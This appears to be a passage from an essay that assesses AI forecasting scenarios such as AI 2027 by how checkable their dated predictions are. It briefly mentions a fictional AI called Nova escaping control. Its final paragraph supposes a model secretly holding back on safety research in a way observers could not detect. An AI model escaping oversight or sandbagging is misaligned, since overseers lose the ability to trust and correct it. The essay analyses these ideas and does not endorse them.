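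AI 2027 tries to discourage racing by making the race end in disaster, and Plan A, published later by the same authors, shows an alternative. But the warning depends on readers accepting the part of the story with the least evidence. In 2026 the leading companies called for a slower pace and two delayed training, but incidents at the companies explain this better than any scenario does. Nobody has measured whether reading AI 2027 makes officials more or less willing to race, so the objection that it encourages racing remains plausible but unproven.

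### What a concrete story makes possible

The AI 2027 team's main defense is that a concrete story exposes its assumptions and lets others check them later. Publishing the model let a critic find an error in the code, and the team has graded its own predictions against the dates it gave. Critics have much less to correct when someone says only that AI could become dangerous within a few decades.

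Other scenarios are also easier to test because they give dates. In the Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario, progress stalls by late 2026. That did not happen, although a plateau could still come later. In its Take-off scenario, research is 1.5 times as fast overall by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project used METR's evidence to estimate a factor of 1.7 for the year to October. In Diplomacy, Nova's escape leads to a hotline between the American and Chinese leaders. The two governments set up a channel for AI incidents in 2026, more than a year before the fictional escape, but without the joint ban on releases that follows in the story.

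The Government Office for Science's scenarios focus on the situation in 2030 and don't track individual advances, because those details could soon be out of date. This should keep the scenarios useful to departments for longer, but it will also take longer to find out whether they are wrong.

Grading of AI 2027 has so far covered the predictions that are easier to check, those about benchmark scores, revenue, data centers and research speed, which can all be measured. Most of the story's claims about alignment can't be checked this way. If a model secretly held back on safety research, an observer would see a well-behaved model and slow progress in safety research, and both could have innocent explanations.
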